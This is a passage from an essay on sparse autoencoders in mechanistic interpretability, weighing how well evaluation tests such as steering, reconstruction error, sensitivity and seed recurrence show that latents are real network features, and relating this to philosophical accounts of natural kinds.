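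Comparing seeds should reveal the difference. If soft-frozen latents from two runs both moved towards f from unrelated starting directions, their similarity would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, below the usual threshold of 0.7. About half of the latents in the ordinary GPT-2 dictionaries recurred in nearly every run, so most of these recurring latents had probably moved much further from their starting directions.

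Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen baseline because they noticed that ordinary decoder directions stay near their starting values while the loss levels off early. They suggest that an SAE can lower its loss by slightly adjusting an almost random dictionary, which would also help explain seed dependence. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs. An SAE that clearly beat the baselines would have better evidence in its favor.

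The tests that the frozen decoder passed depend mainly on when a latent fires. The encoder was free to learn this, so good results are weak evidence about the decoder directions. A large dictionary also makes tests of single latents easier to pass, because the researcher picks the one that best predicts the property from many latents.

### What steering and ablation can show

If ablating a latent or steering with it (usually by raising its activation) changes the network's output, the latent's direction affects what later layers do. But many directions that are not features can have the same kind of effect.

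In the network that represents colors and shapes separately, adding one unit of the "blue square" direction, (blue + square)/√2, increases both "blue" and "square" by 0.71. The network's output becomes more blue and more square, as the latent's description predicts, although it has no separate representation of blue squares. More generally, if a later layer computes w · x, adding a direction d with strength α changes the result by α(w · d), so any direction that isn't perpendicular to w has an effect.

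Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on RAVEL, a benchmark in which researchers try to change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, they transfer latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more. SAEs with frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62, and soft-frozen ones scored up to 0.78. The procedure learns which latents to transfer, and many random directions together can produce almost any change in the activation. A successful edit therefore shows that a set of latents can control the information, but not that each latent is a unit of the network.

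In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) compared SAEs with dictionaries built from known properties. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier research on the circuit for this task had identified three important properties: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. To get a direction for "Mary" as the unrepeated name, for example, Makelov et al. averaged the activations over all prompts with that property and subtracted the overall average.

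Some SAEs trained on these sentences could edit the three properties about as well as the supervised dictionary, which is good evidence that SAEs can capture information the network uses. But Makelov and colleagues designed the comparison to accept any equally useful set of directions, so it can't identify the network's own units. They also tried a different, more expressive set of properties for the supervised dictionary, and the dictionary learned to approximate the original directions through a change of variables. So even researchers who know the task well may be able to describe it with more than one list of properties.

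### Whether interventions stay separate

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether steering one concept affects others. They generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Most latents were associated with only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A classifier needed at least ten latents before its performance levelled off.

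The researchers then set the most influential latent for each concept to five times its maximum activation and measured the effects with probes at the network's last layer. They defined selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on the others. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma, mean selectivity was about 0.25, so the side effects totaled about four times the intended effect. If the total covers all seven to nine values of the other three concepts, each value moved about half as much as the target on average. Some latents were much more selective, and the best scored about 1.2.

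The probes were at chance on concepts other than their own, so they probably did not cause these side effects. Steering results also changed little when the researchers correlated two concepts in the SAEs' training data at 0.9 instead of 0.1. A latent that fires for only one concept can therefore still affect several others. The intervention may exaggerate this, because five times the maximum activation is far outside the normal range.

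Steering with two latents at once had an effect almost equal to the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that the latents act on separate subspaces. But if later layers respond almost linearly, effects add up even for overlapping directions, such as "blue" and "blue square".

Effects that don't add up would be more informative. Suppose a network has a separate unit for blue squares that activates only when both properties are present. Adding the "blue" and "square" directions together should then have an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. Researchers could run the same test on latents that seem to be combinations, such as one for "the" in physics text, by adding the directions for their parts. If the effects add up at ordinary strengths, the combined latent is probably a product of the SAE. Mueller and colleagues'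 four concepts can't settle this because they were independent by design.

The experiment on the word "short" was also more informative than ordinary ablation, because it showed which part of the latent mattered.

### Matching latents in different networks

A latent that recurs in two networks is probably not an accident of how one of them was trained. Bricken and colleagues found similar latents in a separately trained model. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) identified corresponding latents in language models with different architectures.

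Two separately trained networks represent information in different coordinates, so their decoder directions can't be compared directly. Researchers can instead compare when latents fire on the same text, but this makes latents for single tokens easy to match. Two random networks could each have a latent that fires only on "Tuesday", and their activations would agree closely even though neither network had learned anything. Researchers could also match the trained network's latents against a random network's to estimate how much of a match comes from the text alone. Matches that appear only between trained networks, especially for latents that respond to many different words, would be better evidence that the networks had learned something.

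Shared training data could explain some of those matches too. Two networks trained on the same text learn from the same common combinations, and two SAEs with the same sparsity rule might then learn the same combined latents. The SAEs' training text also matters. Gerasimov and colleagues cite *FaithfulSAE* (Cho and colleagues, 2025) as reporting that latents recur more often across seeds when SAEs are trained on text that the model generated.

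Training the networks on different text, and their SAEs with different sparsity rules, would reduce these shared influences but not eliminate them, since any two collections of English text have a lot in common. Because of this overlap, a match between latents can't show whether both networks use the matched pattern as a unit. But the overlap doesn't make a latent an artifact. A network can learn a real pattern because it is common in the training data.

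Matches between layers of the same network are weaker evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-2 latents with a match in the next layer were mostly stable. But each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so many directions would persist even if the next layer did not use them.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE could also have no latent for some features, and the difference between an activation and its reconstruction may contain them. Latents that fire too weakly, as they do under an L1 penalty, can also contribute to this error, so not all of it comes from missing features.

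Explained variance is a poor measure of how many features an SAE has missed, because it depends mostly on common ones. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations made from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. The SAEs had the same number of latents and the same average L0. When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but the BatchTopK SAE had a close match for only three features. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so it was possible to find them.

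In a second test, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features, about five times as many as the others, which recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. In this data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%.

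These tests may be harder than recovering features from a language model. They had one active feature for every five dimensions, while the Gemma SAEs had one active latent for every 7 to 29 dimensions. Less interference could make recovery easier in a language model, though Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations between features would make it even harder.

Makelov and colleagues tested whether the error contains information necessary for the task. They replaced an activation with its average plus the error term, which removes the prompt-specific information the dictionary had captured, and compared the result with using the average alone. If adding the error makes the network more likely to predict "Mary" over "John", the dictionary has missed information relevant to the task. The supervised dictionary passed this test, and its reconstruction was also enough for the network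 to do the task.

Researchers often add the SAE's reconstruction error back when they intervene on a latent. Mueller and colleagues did this, as did Chanin and colleagues with "short". This isolates the latent's effect, but it also lets the network keep using information the SAE missed, so an intervention can succeed even with a very incomplete dictionary.

### Whether latents fire when they should

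A latent may also fail to activate on text that its description covers. Tian, Tian and Hu measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) without relying on a written description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated a latent and asked for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. In early tests, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

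In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, most of those tested had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages were similar to the original examples, people compared the two without knowing whether each new passage had activated its latent. They judged 79% of the 62 passages that had failed to activate their latents indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that had activated them.

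Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. It also fell as dictionary size increased in all seven kinds of SAE from the SAEBench collection, including Matryoshka SAEs. Sensitivity rose with L0. Both trends remained in the Gemma Scope SAEs after the researchers controlled for how often latents fired.

The size of the decline is less certain because the researchers excluded latents that were rare or needed a lot of context. This removed 51% of the sample at the smallest dictionary size and 79% at the largest, so the comparison covers a smaller and perhaps simpler part of the larger dictionaries.

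As with absorption, low sensitivity may mean that the SAE has left a gap or that the network distinguishes passages that look the same to people. High sensitivity doesn't show that the network learned the feature, since a latent that fires on every "Tuesday" would probably score well even in a random network. Tian and colleagues' test is therefore a good way to check whether a person can rely on a latent to detect something, but not whether the network uses it.

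### The Atomic Interpretable Unit evaluation

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from what an explanation needs. They argue that a dictionary should provide atomic interpretable units, the basic parts to which people can attribute a network's behavior. Such a dictionary should meet five criteria:

- No two latents represent the same concept.
- Every concept has a latent.
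- Every latent represents only one concept.
- Every latent is sometimes active.
- Only a few latents are active on any input.

They examined more than 600 SAEs, focusing on each latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation on an input. A few latents can be very dominant. The ten that fired most often typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input, even though the dictionaries had thousands of latents.

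To test descriptions, Zhang and Wang had a language model rank three passages by how strongly they should activate a latent. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it, but it persisted among latents that fired equally often. It was larger in some designs, such as BatchTopK SAEs, where the score rose from 61.5% for the most dominant quarter to 69.9% for the least dominant.

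Dominant latents also had about 1.6 times the average number of near-duplicates, meaning other latents with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. Zhang and Wang call one cause feature sharding, in which several latents have almost the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts.

They give an example of two latents from a Pythia-160M dictionary, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the latents fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Their decoder directions still had a similarity of 0.74. The researchers added each direction to the activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. The two directions raised the model's score for the word "aim" by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their patterns of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

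This suggests that later layers respond similarly to the two latents, so the SAE may have divided one direction according to context. But the network might still distinguish "the" from "whose" through some other direction, and we would expect similar decoder directions to have similar effects. Testing more examples and more target words would strengthen the evidence. The same test could show whether the narrower latents from a reported split have different effects or only different labels.

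The five criteria depend on a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail, so they don't determine which list of features belongs to the network. "Dog" and "labrador" could both be good units for explanation, but someone has to decide whether a dictionary with only "dog" is incomplete or one with a latent for every breed is too finely divided. Zhang and Wang also say that meeting the criteria isn't enough to show that later layers use the latents.

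### Which tests distinguish the network from the method

The tests differ in what they can rule out:

| Result | Where it can also occur | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A good automatic description | Random networks and soft-frozen SAEs | Latents with no recognizable pattern |
| High explained variance | Soft-frozen SAEs and dictionaries that miss most features | A very inaccurate reconstruction |
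| Steering or editing works | Combined directions and, to a lesser extent, frozen decoders | Directions that later layers ignore |
| High sensitivity | Latents for single tokens | Large gaps in what a latent detects |
| Recurrence across seeds | Combinations that the loss favors in every run | Dependence on a particular starting point |
| Recurrence across networks | Patterns in shared text | An accident of one network's training |

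In GPT-2, recurrence across seeds clearly separated the trained network from a random one. Description scores separated the two in a one-layer model but not in the largest Pythia model. But if every run learns "blue square", recurrence can't show whether the network's feature is "blue" or "blue square". Interventions can show this only when the two possibilities predict different results, for example about whether the effects of "blue" and "square" add up. We would have much better reason to call a latent a feature of the network if it recurred across seeds and sparsity rules and also passed such a test than if it had only a good description and an effect on the output.

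## What makes a natural kind, and whether features qualify

Gold, tigers and electrons are standard examples of natural kinds. For neural networks, we can ask whether a particular feature, such as "starts with S", is a natural kind, and separately whether "feature" is itself a good scientific category, as "chemical element" is in chemistry. Particular features could be natural kinds even if "feature" isn't a good category, just as every weed belongs to a species even though "weed" isn't a botanical category. Dandelions and bindweed are both called weeds because gardeners don't want them, and they have little else in common.

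Whether features are a natural kind also depends on what the members of the kind would be. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for a property of its input. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. A direction in activation space is a vehicle, and the Golden Gate Bridge could be its content. Words that start with S have little else in common, so they are a poor candidate for a natural kind. But the network's internal states when it reads those words may share causes and effects, so the states could form a natural kind.

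### "Grue" and the word "short"

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why some predicates support predictions and others don't. He invented the word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds examined later.

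We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since a definition of "green" can need one too. Suppose "bleen" applies to things that are blue if people examine them before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". Goodman's own answer was that "green", unlike "grue", is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions.

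An absorbed latent is similar to "grue". Latent 6510's strongest examples all fit the description "starts with S", so someone who relied on them would wrongly expect it to fire on "short". Peng and colleagues found a similar case in SAEs for a Gemini embedding model. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on 96% of inputs starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding latent for the letter A fired on only 24% and 34% of those inputs, respectively, because "ab" and "ap" had separate latents.

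The comparison has limits. The gap in latent 6510 has a cause that researchers can investigate, and they can partly fill it by also using latent 1085. Ablating latent 1085 provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. It suggests that the network uses much the same direction for "short" as for other S words, so a prediction based on that direction carries over to "short", while one based on latent 6510 fails.

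Entrenchment is also a reason to be careful with labels, because a word like "deception" can be entrenched in English without being a good category for a network's states. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* points out that it is circular to derive a label from a latent's examples and then confirm it with the same examples. The paper recommends predicting the concept by an independent method, such as examining the weights, before looking at what activates the latent.

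W. V. Quine's "Natural Kinds" (1969) connected successful prediction with similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. Quine thought natural selection helped explain why people's sense of similarity suits the world, since animals that made bad predictions tended to die before they reproduced. Training puts a network under similar pressure to group inputs in ways that help it predict text. The network could form groupings that people lack, such as base64 that encodes ordinary text. But this argument supports the network's groupings more than the SAE's, because an SAE is trained for sparse reconstruction and usually not for prediction.

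Quine also held that the things outside a kind need not form a kind. Things that aren't ravens, for example, have little in common. Absorption can produce a latent for dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. That category depends partly on what it excludes, so it changes whenever the dictionary gains a latent for another breed.

### Isotopes, jade and blue squares

In the 1980s and 1990s, Richard Boyd developed an account of why kinds support predictions. On his account, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property has to be present in every member. Tigers usually have stripes and four legs because they share ancestry, interbreed and develop in similar ways, but a three-legged white tiger is still a tiger.

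On this account, a category can divide into smaller ones and remain a kind. Carbon's isotopes all have six protons, which explains why they form almost the same chemical bonds. They differ in the number of neutrons, which explains why carbon-14 decays and carbon-12 doesn't. Carbon and carbon-14 are both useful categories because each supports some predictions better than the other does. Similarly, the broad base64 category covers most of what can be predicted from the base64 latents, and the split between letters and digits explains an exception.

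Splitting alone is therefore no objection to realism about features, but it becomes a problem when a dictionary keeps only the narrow categories. A chemist with a word for each isotope of carbon but none for carbon itself would have to learn the chemistry of each isotope separately. A dictionary with latents for commas and periods but none for punctuation similarly lacks the general category, though the network itself may still have it.

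Some categories should split because their members have too little in common. "Jade" is a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different compositions. Peng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, and the Transformers films and toys. A dictionary of 131,072 latents had separate latents for these subjects. The network may connect them because their names are related, but they have few other properties in common.

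"Blue square" is harder to classify, because an SAE can learn it whether or not the network has a unit for the combination. On Boyd's account, "blue square" is a kind of network state only if something in the network holds the two properties together, such as a unit that activates only when both are present. If the network processes them separately, the latent is a compound of two kinds. Learning the same latent in every training run would not settle which is the case, because the answer depends on causes within the network.

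### Where a mechanism begins and ends

In "Mechanisms and Natural Kinds" (2009), the philosopher Carl Craver examined the rule that scientists should split a kind if different mechanisms explain different cases of it, and combine two kinds if the same mechanism explains both. Craver argued that the mechanisms alone don't determine how to apply this rule, because scientists must also decide how similar two mechanisms have to be to count as the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. These decisions depend partly on what the scientists want to explain, although the causal relations themselves don't.

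Zhang and Wang studied latents for "the" and for possessives such as "whose". Although these rarely fired together, adding either direction had nearly the same effect on the model's output. They are two categories if the mechanism includes whatever makes each latent fire, but may be one if it includes only the effect on later layers. A researcher who wants to detect possessives has a reason to separate them, while one who wants to change the output may not.

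In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré defends a more permissive view that he calls promiscuous realism. Nature contains many real similarities, so there are many legitimate ways to classify the same things. Botanists traditionally placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but cooks have good reasons to group them differently. In the same way, a researcher could group colored shapes by color or by shape, and both groupings would reflect real similarities. Dupré's view therefore doesn't require latents to form a tree.

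This view can justify using dictionaries of different sizes for different purposes, but it gives less support to differences caused by the random seed. Botanists and cooks classify plants differently because they want to know different things. Two SAEs that differ only in their seeds serve the same purpose, so nobody has a reason to want their latents to differ. Both sets of latents may still reflect real similarities, but good reconstruction of the activations isn't enough to show this.

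### Patterns at more than one level

Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a test that doesn't depend on finding a mechanism. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than listing every item. The description may contain some errors, and the pattern is real whether or not anyone has noticed it.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, move one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who recognizes a glider can predict where it will be without calculating the state of each cell. Only cells appear in the rules, but gliders are real patterns because recognizing them makes prediction much easier.

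SAEs pass a version of this test. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that describing a GPT-2 activation with an SAE takes about a quarter as many bits as listing its entries, with a small loss of accuracy. But the test is easy to pass, since even SAEs whose decoder directions stayed near their random starting values reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Passing Dennett's test shows that the activations contain patterns, but it gives little reason to think that each latent is one of them.

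Dennett also accepted that two people could see different patterns in the same data, each with a different amount of noise, and both make good predictions. On this view, "dog" and "labrador" could both be real, and so could "blue square" if it makes prediction easier. James Ladyman and Don Ross set a stricter standard in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). Roughly, a pattern must also carry information that can't be obtained more efficiently from another real pattern. If a network processes color and shape separately, the latents for "blue" and "square" already predict everything that "blue square" does, so the combined latent probably doesn't meet this standard.

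*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on linguistics and language models, applies Dennett's idea to grammar, arguing that a linguistic theory can describe something real in a network even if no circuit corresponds to it directly. Two commentators, Nefdt and Ladyman, question whether such patterns are in the language or in the head. Another, Millière, thinks this view understates what mechanistic interpretability could show about how a network solves a linguistic task. According to the reply, that research is welcome but unlikely to give clean answers about which algorithms are the real ones. The same doubt applies to features, since a pattern can be useful at one level without being a separate part at a lower one.

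### Detection by independent means

William Wimsatt proposed a different test in "Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination" (1981). We have good reason to think something is real, and not an artifact, if we can detect it in several independent ways. Suppose three methods each have a 20% chance of reporting a feature that doesn't exist. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is 0.8%. If the errors have the same cause, that chance could be as high as 20%.

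Wimsatt warned that methods often seem more independent than they are. He discussed mathematical models of group selection, the theory that evolution can favor traits because they benefit a group. Group selection looked weak in many of these models because of simplifying assumptions they shared.

Training 96 SAEs from different seeds carries a similar risk, because every run uses the same sparsity rule and training data. Agreement among these SAEs is much less informative than agreement among 96 different methods.

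Changing the training data is a better test. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text and found that 26–59% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in another. The share was at most 15%, and usually close to zero, for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. The recurring latents therefore don't seem to result only from similarities in the data. But some of the collections overlapped, and all the SAEs used the same TopK design.

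The S direction does fairly well by Wimsatt's standard. A linear probe found it using labeled words and no sparsity penalty, and an ablation showed that it affected spelling. Latent 6510 does less well because its gap depends on which other latents are in the dictionary. A latent can therefore correspond to something real without detecting it accurately.

### The case for a canonical list

Realists about a canonical list think a network has one correct set of features and that a good enough method could find it. Peng and colleagues give the strongest recent case for this view. They argue that if activations are sums of a few features from a fixed list, larger dictionaries should recover more of that list, starting with the most common features. The 70% of directions that persisted in every larger dictionary fit this prediction.

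They also argue that splitting can be temporary. As the dictionaries grew, the general latent for A became less accurate, then recovered. When they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, the decline disappeared. This suggests the smaller dictionaries had too few active latents to keep both general and specific features. The largest Gemini dictionary had 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents. One chain went from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

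They explain the pressure towards basic features by imagining someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. That person could invent one word for the pair, but would then need another for a tree without a sidewalk. With a limited vocabulary, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would work better. They also point out that nearly all human languages have words for some of the same concepts, such as "river" and "knee". These shared words are weaker support than they seem, because people share bodies and needs as well as a world. The argument also depends on trees often occurring without sidewalks. In the example where every object has both a color and a shape, the combined latents have the lower loss.

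The theory guarantees less than the experiments found. Let pᵢ be the frequency of feature i, and let T(m) be the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. An SAE with m latents is certain to recover feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only as √m. For 4,096 latents this is 64, multiplied by an unknown constant, whereas about 2,900 latents persisted. Peng and colleagues also recovered many more features than the guarantee in simulations, so the bound is probably loose. But the experiments could also have found common combinations that suit an SAE of any size. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the results may not hold for the activations inside a model that generates text.

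Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue for realism by adapting the no-miracles argument, which holds that the success of science would be miraculous if its theories weren't at least approximately true. Neural networks make accurate predictions about new data, so their representations probably correspond to something in the world. If a researcher's explanation predicts the network's activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the activations are representations, the explanation probably matches how the network works. They conclude that we should be realists about features as variables of the network's computation, and that each network contains a unique ideal explanation of its behavior.

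The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for a representation. The activations must contain information about a property, the network must use that information, and changing the activations must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. These criteria are stricter than requiring that a feature be well described, and they make clear what it means for a network to misrepresent something.

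The argument gives better support for the claim that representations exist than for the claim that there is a unique list of them. In the color example, the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries are both perfectly faithful under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which compares an explanation's activations with the network's. "Blue square" can also meet Harding's three criteria, since changing a red circle's activation could make the network treat it as a blue square. The argument would favor a unique list only if wrong lists rarely succeeded, but SAEs with nearly random decoder directions do well on many tests.

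Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that SAE explanations depend on theory, because using an SAE means assuming that features are sparse and linear. This is compatible with realism, since every scientific instrument depends on some theory. But an SAE's success supports these assumptions only if an SAE with different assumptions would have done worse.

### Smith's argument against the strong feature hypothesis

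The best-known criticism of the canonical list comes from Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The strong feature hypothesis holds that everything a network represents corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. If both claims were true, a large enough list of directions and their meanings would completely describe the network. Smith accepts that many concepts have directions but doubts both general claims.

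His first objection is that "simple concept" has no clear meaning. "Dog" seems simple, but someone could treat it as a compound of breeds, or treat "greyhound" as equally simple. A longer list of features can also be more precise and explain less. He compares an ever-longer list to the memory of Funes, a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who remembers everything and invents a separate name for every number, but can't understand why a number system is better.

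A second objection is that some parts of a computation may not correspond to anything in the input, such as the counter a program needs to repeat a step ten times. A direction can also have different roles in different circuits. Smith found that some latents in small Pythia models indicated whether a noun was singular or plural, although the examples that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific. A list that describes each latent by those examples would miss the more general role.

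His third objection draws on Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program might store the rule for how a knight moves, or it might have many smaller processes that together produce legal knight moves without storing the rule anywhere. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other games, may choose a move because a long search favored it. The program represents the choice explicitly, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith argues that some representations must be tacit, because a system that always looked up a rule would need another rule for how to apply it.

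One of several replies in the comments was that no existing experiment could show whether the first part of the hypothesis was false or the directions were just hard for people to understand. Smith answered that a structure that had a clear role but didn't fit the model would count against it, and gave the circular representations of weekdays as an example. He thought that if defenders broadened the definition of a feature to include circles, the hypothesis would become too vague to test.

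Another reader pointed out that if a network has to make a yes-or-no decision based on a property, a flat boundary between the two answers has a direction perpendicular to it. This explains why directions might be common, but it doesn't show that everything important has one.

Smith also noted that the hypothesis seemed to predict that large enough SAEs would converge on one set of features, and he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Peng and colleagues have since found some evidence of partial convergence, but not of a complete list of features.

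In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have made a better title. He now thinks one argument probably always refuted versions of the hypothesis in which each direction has a single meaning. The argument is that if a network understands a concept by activating a feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept.

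This is a good objection to using a feature as a complete explanation of understanding, but not to the existence of features. A direction could represent Arabic because of what activates it and how later layers use it, without understanding anything itself. This is close to the usual philosophical account of representation that Williams and colleagues describe. Smith himself thinks it is easier to defend a weaker version in which networks compute mainly with directions, but people may not be able to interpret all of them.

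### The stable part of the list

Someone can reject the idea of a complete list of features and still be a realist about the features that recur. About half the latents in one set of GPT-2 SAEs were stable across seeds, while few were stable when the network had random weights. This position explains why some latents are worth studying even though others change from run to run, and it allows for new features as methods improve.

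Its weakness is that stability comes in degrees and depends on the method. The 95% recurrence that Gerasimov and colleagues required of a stable latent is an arbitrary cutoff, and many more latents reached it with an L1 penalty than with a TopK rule. A realist therefore has better reason to believe in latents that recur under several sparsity rules as well as several seeds. Such latents are also less likely to recur only because every run has the same bias, though they still might.

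### Several correct lists

Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They say that the best decomposition may depend on the purpose, and that a network need not have one true decomposition. Biologists, for example, study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which are the real parts. One may treat a neuron's firing as a single event, and another may explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels.

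This position fits well with the evidence on dictionary size. Leask and colleagues found that the best dictionary size depended on the property they wanted to predict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the researcher's goals, although they think the ideal explanation inside the network is unique. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision".

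A list of features can still be wrong even if more than one list can be correct. If listing "blue square" implies that the two properties have a joint effect, and an experiment shows that they act separately, the list makes a false prediction at any level of detail. A list can also include a latent with a gap that serves no obvious purpose, such as the one at "short". That gap makes the latent worse at detecting words that start with S, and it isn't needed for detecting "short" because latent 1085 already does that.

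### Subspaces and manifolds as the real units

Another option is to be a realist about the geometry but not about the individual latents. There is a precedent in physics, where Fresnel's equations for light survived the rejection of the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves. The philosopher John Worrall argued in 1989 that scientists had been right about the structure of light, though wrong about what it was made of. Similarly, two SAEs could learn different latents but describe the same subspace.

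Engels and colleagues' interventions on the weekday circle support this position, as does the finding that GPT-2's unstable latents spanned similar subspaces across runs. But a subspace isn't automatically a better unit than a direction. The unstable latents spanned more than half of GPT-2's dimensions, which is too many to count as one feature. Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays formed seven clusters in Llama 3.1 8B, so separate latents may describe them better than a continuous circle.

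The choice also affects what it means to count features. Grindrod (2026) argues that if SAE features are countable, they do not undermine holism about meaning, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many other words. They might seem to undermine it because the model would build meanings from separate features instead. Countability is harder to interpret for a continuous manifold, which could count as one feature or as infinitely many points.

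### Latents as useful instruments

An instrumentalist doesn't need to decide which latents are real. Researchers can use latents to form hypotheses, find errors and notice distinctions that nobody had looked for, such as the one between two types of base64. They can then test each hypothesis without the SAE. In his review, Smith describes SAEs as more useful for approximation and exploration than for finding a network's true variables. He also thinks realism about SAE features has become much less common.

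Instrumentalism can accept seed dependence more easily than the other positions can, because two SAEs trained from different seeds can learn different features and both be useful. But instrumentalists still need to know when an SAE will fail, and that often depends on what its latents detect. A latent labeled "deception" could miss some cases of deception, as in the gap at "short". To predict such failures, researchers need to know something about how the latent relates to the network's own representations. Mechanistic Validity says that the label implies that the model has a concept of deception, while the evidence supports only a more limited claim about the direction.

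### Whether "feature" is a kind

"Chemical element" is a useful category because chemists can make general claims about all elements. The number of protons identifies each one, and the periodic table relates that number to chemical behavior. For "feature" to be a similar category, some general claims would have to hold for features because they are features, not only because an SAE found them.

Some candidate generalizations are about features. The theory of superposition predicts that features interfere less if they seldom occur together, and features that later layers read linearly should have additive effects. But many of the best-supported generalizations are about latents. For example, common latents recur more often across seeds, and larger dictionaries have more absorption. These generalizations might describe features indirectly, or they might describe only how SAEs learn.

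The things researchers call features also vary widely, including word fragments, first letters, days of the week, positions along a curve and perhaps counters with no meaning in the text. These may have no more in common than weeds do, even if each one is real. But a varied category can still be useful. Biologists have learned a great deal about inheritance while using "gene" in several senses.

Whether the differences matter depends on the claim. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model has a basic form of understanding when it forms features as directions. Their argument requires some directions that connect different examples of a concept, but it doesn't seem to require a complete or unique list of features. A claim about how many features a network has would require a definite way to tell one feature from another.

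*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, compares listing a model's features with naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. Biologists had good reasons to recognize many species before Darwin, but the theory of evolution explained why organisms fall into such groups and why some boundaries are unclear. Interpretability doesn't yet have a comparable theory of why a network develops particular features and what makes two of them distinct. Such a theory could show that "feature" is a single kind or replace the term with several more precise ones.

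## What happens to principles stated in terms of features

Several principles of mechanistic interpretability are claims about features: a network has more features than dimensions, it represents them as directions, different networks share them, and they form circuits. These principles don't specify which dictionary of features they refer to. Some hold for any reasonable dictionary, while others can be true of one dictionary and false of another trained on the same activations.

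### Counting features

According to Elhage and colleagues, superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions", so checking for it requires counting the features. Suppose the network with three colors and three shapes stores them in a six-dimensional layer, with a perpendicular direction for each property. The layer isn't in superposition if we count features with a dictionary of six latents, one per property, but it is if we use a dictionary of nine, one per combination. Both dictionaries reconstruct every object exactly, so we can't tell from the activations which count is right.

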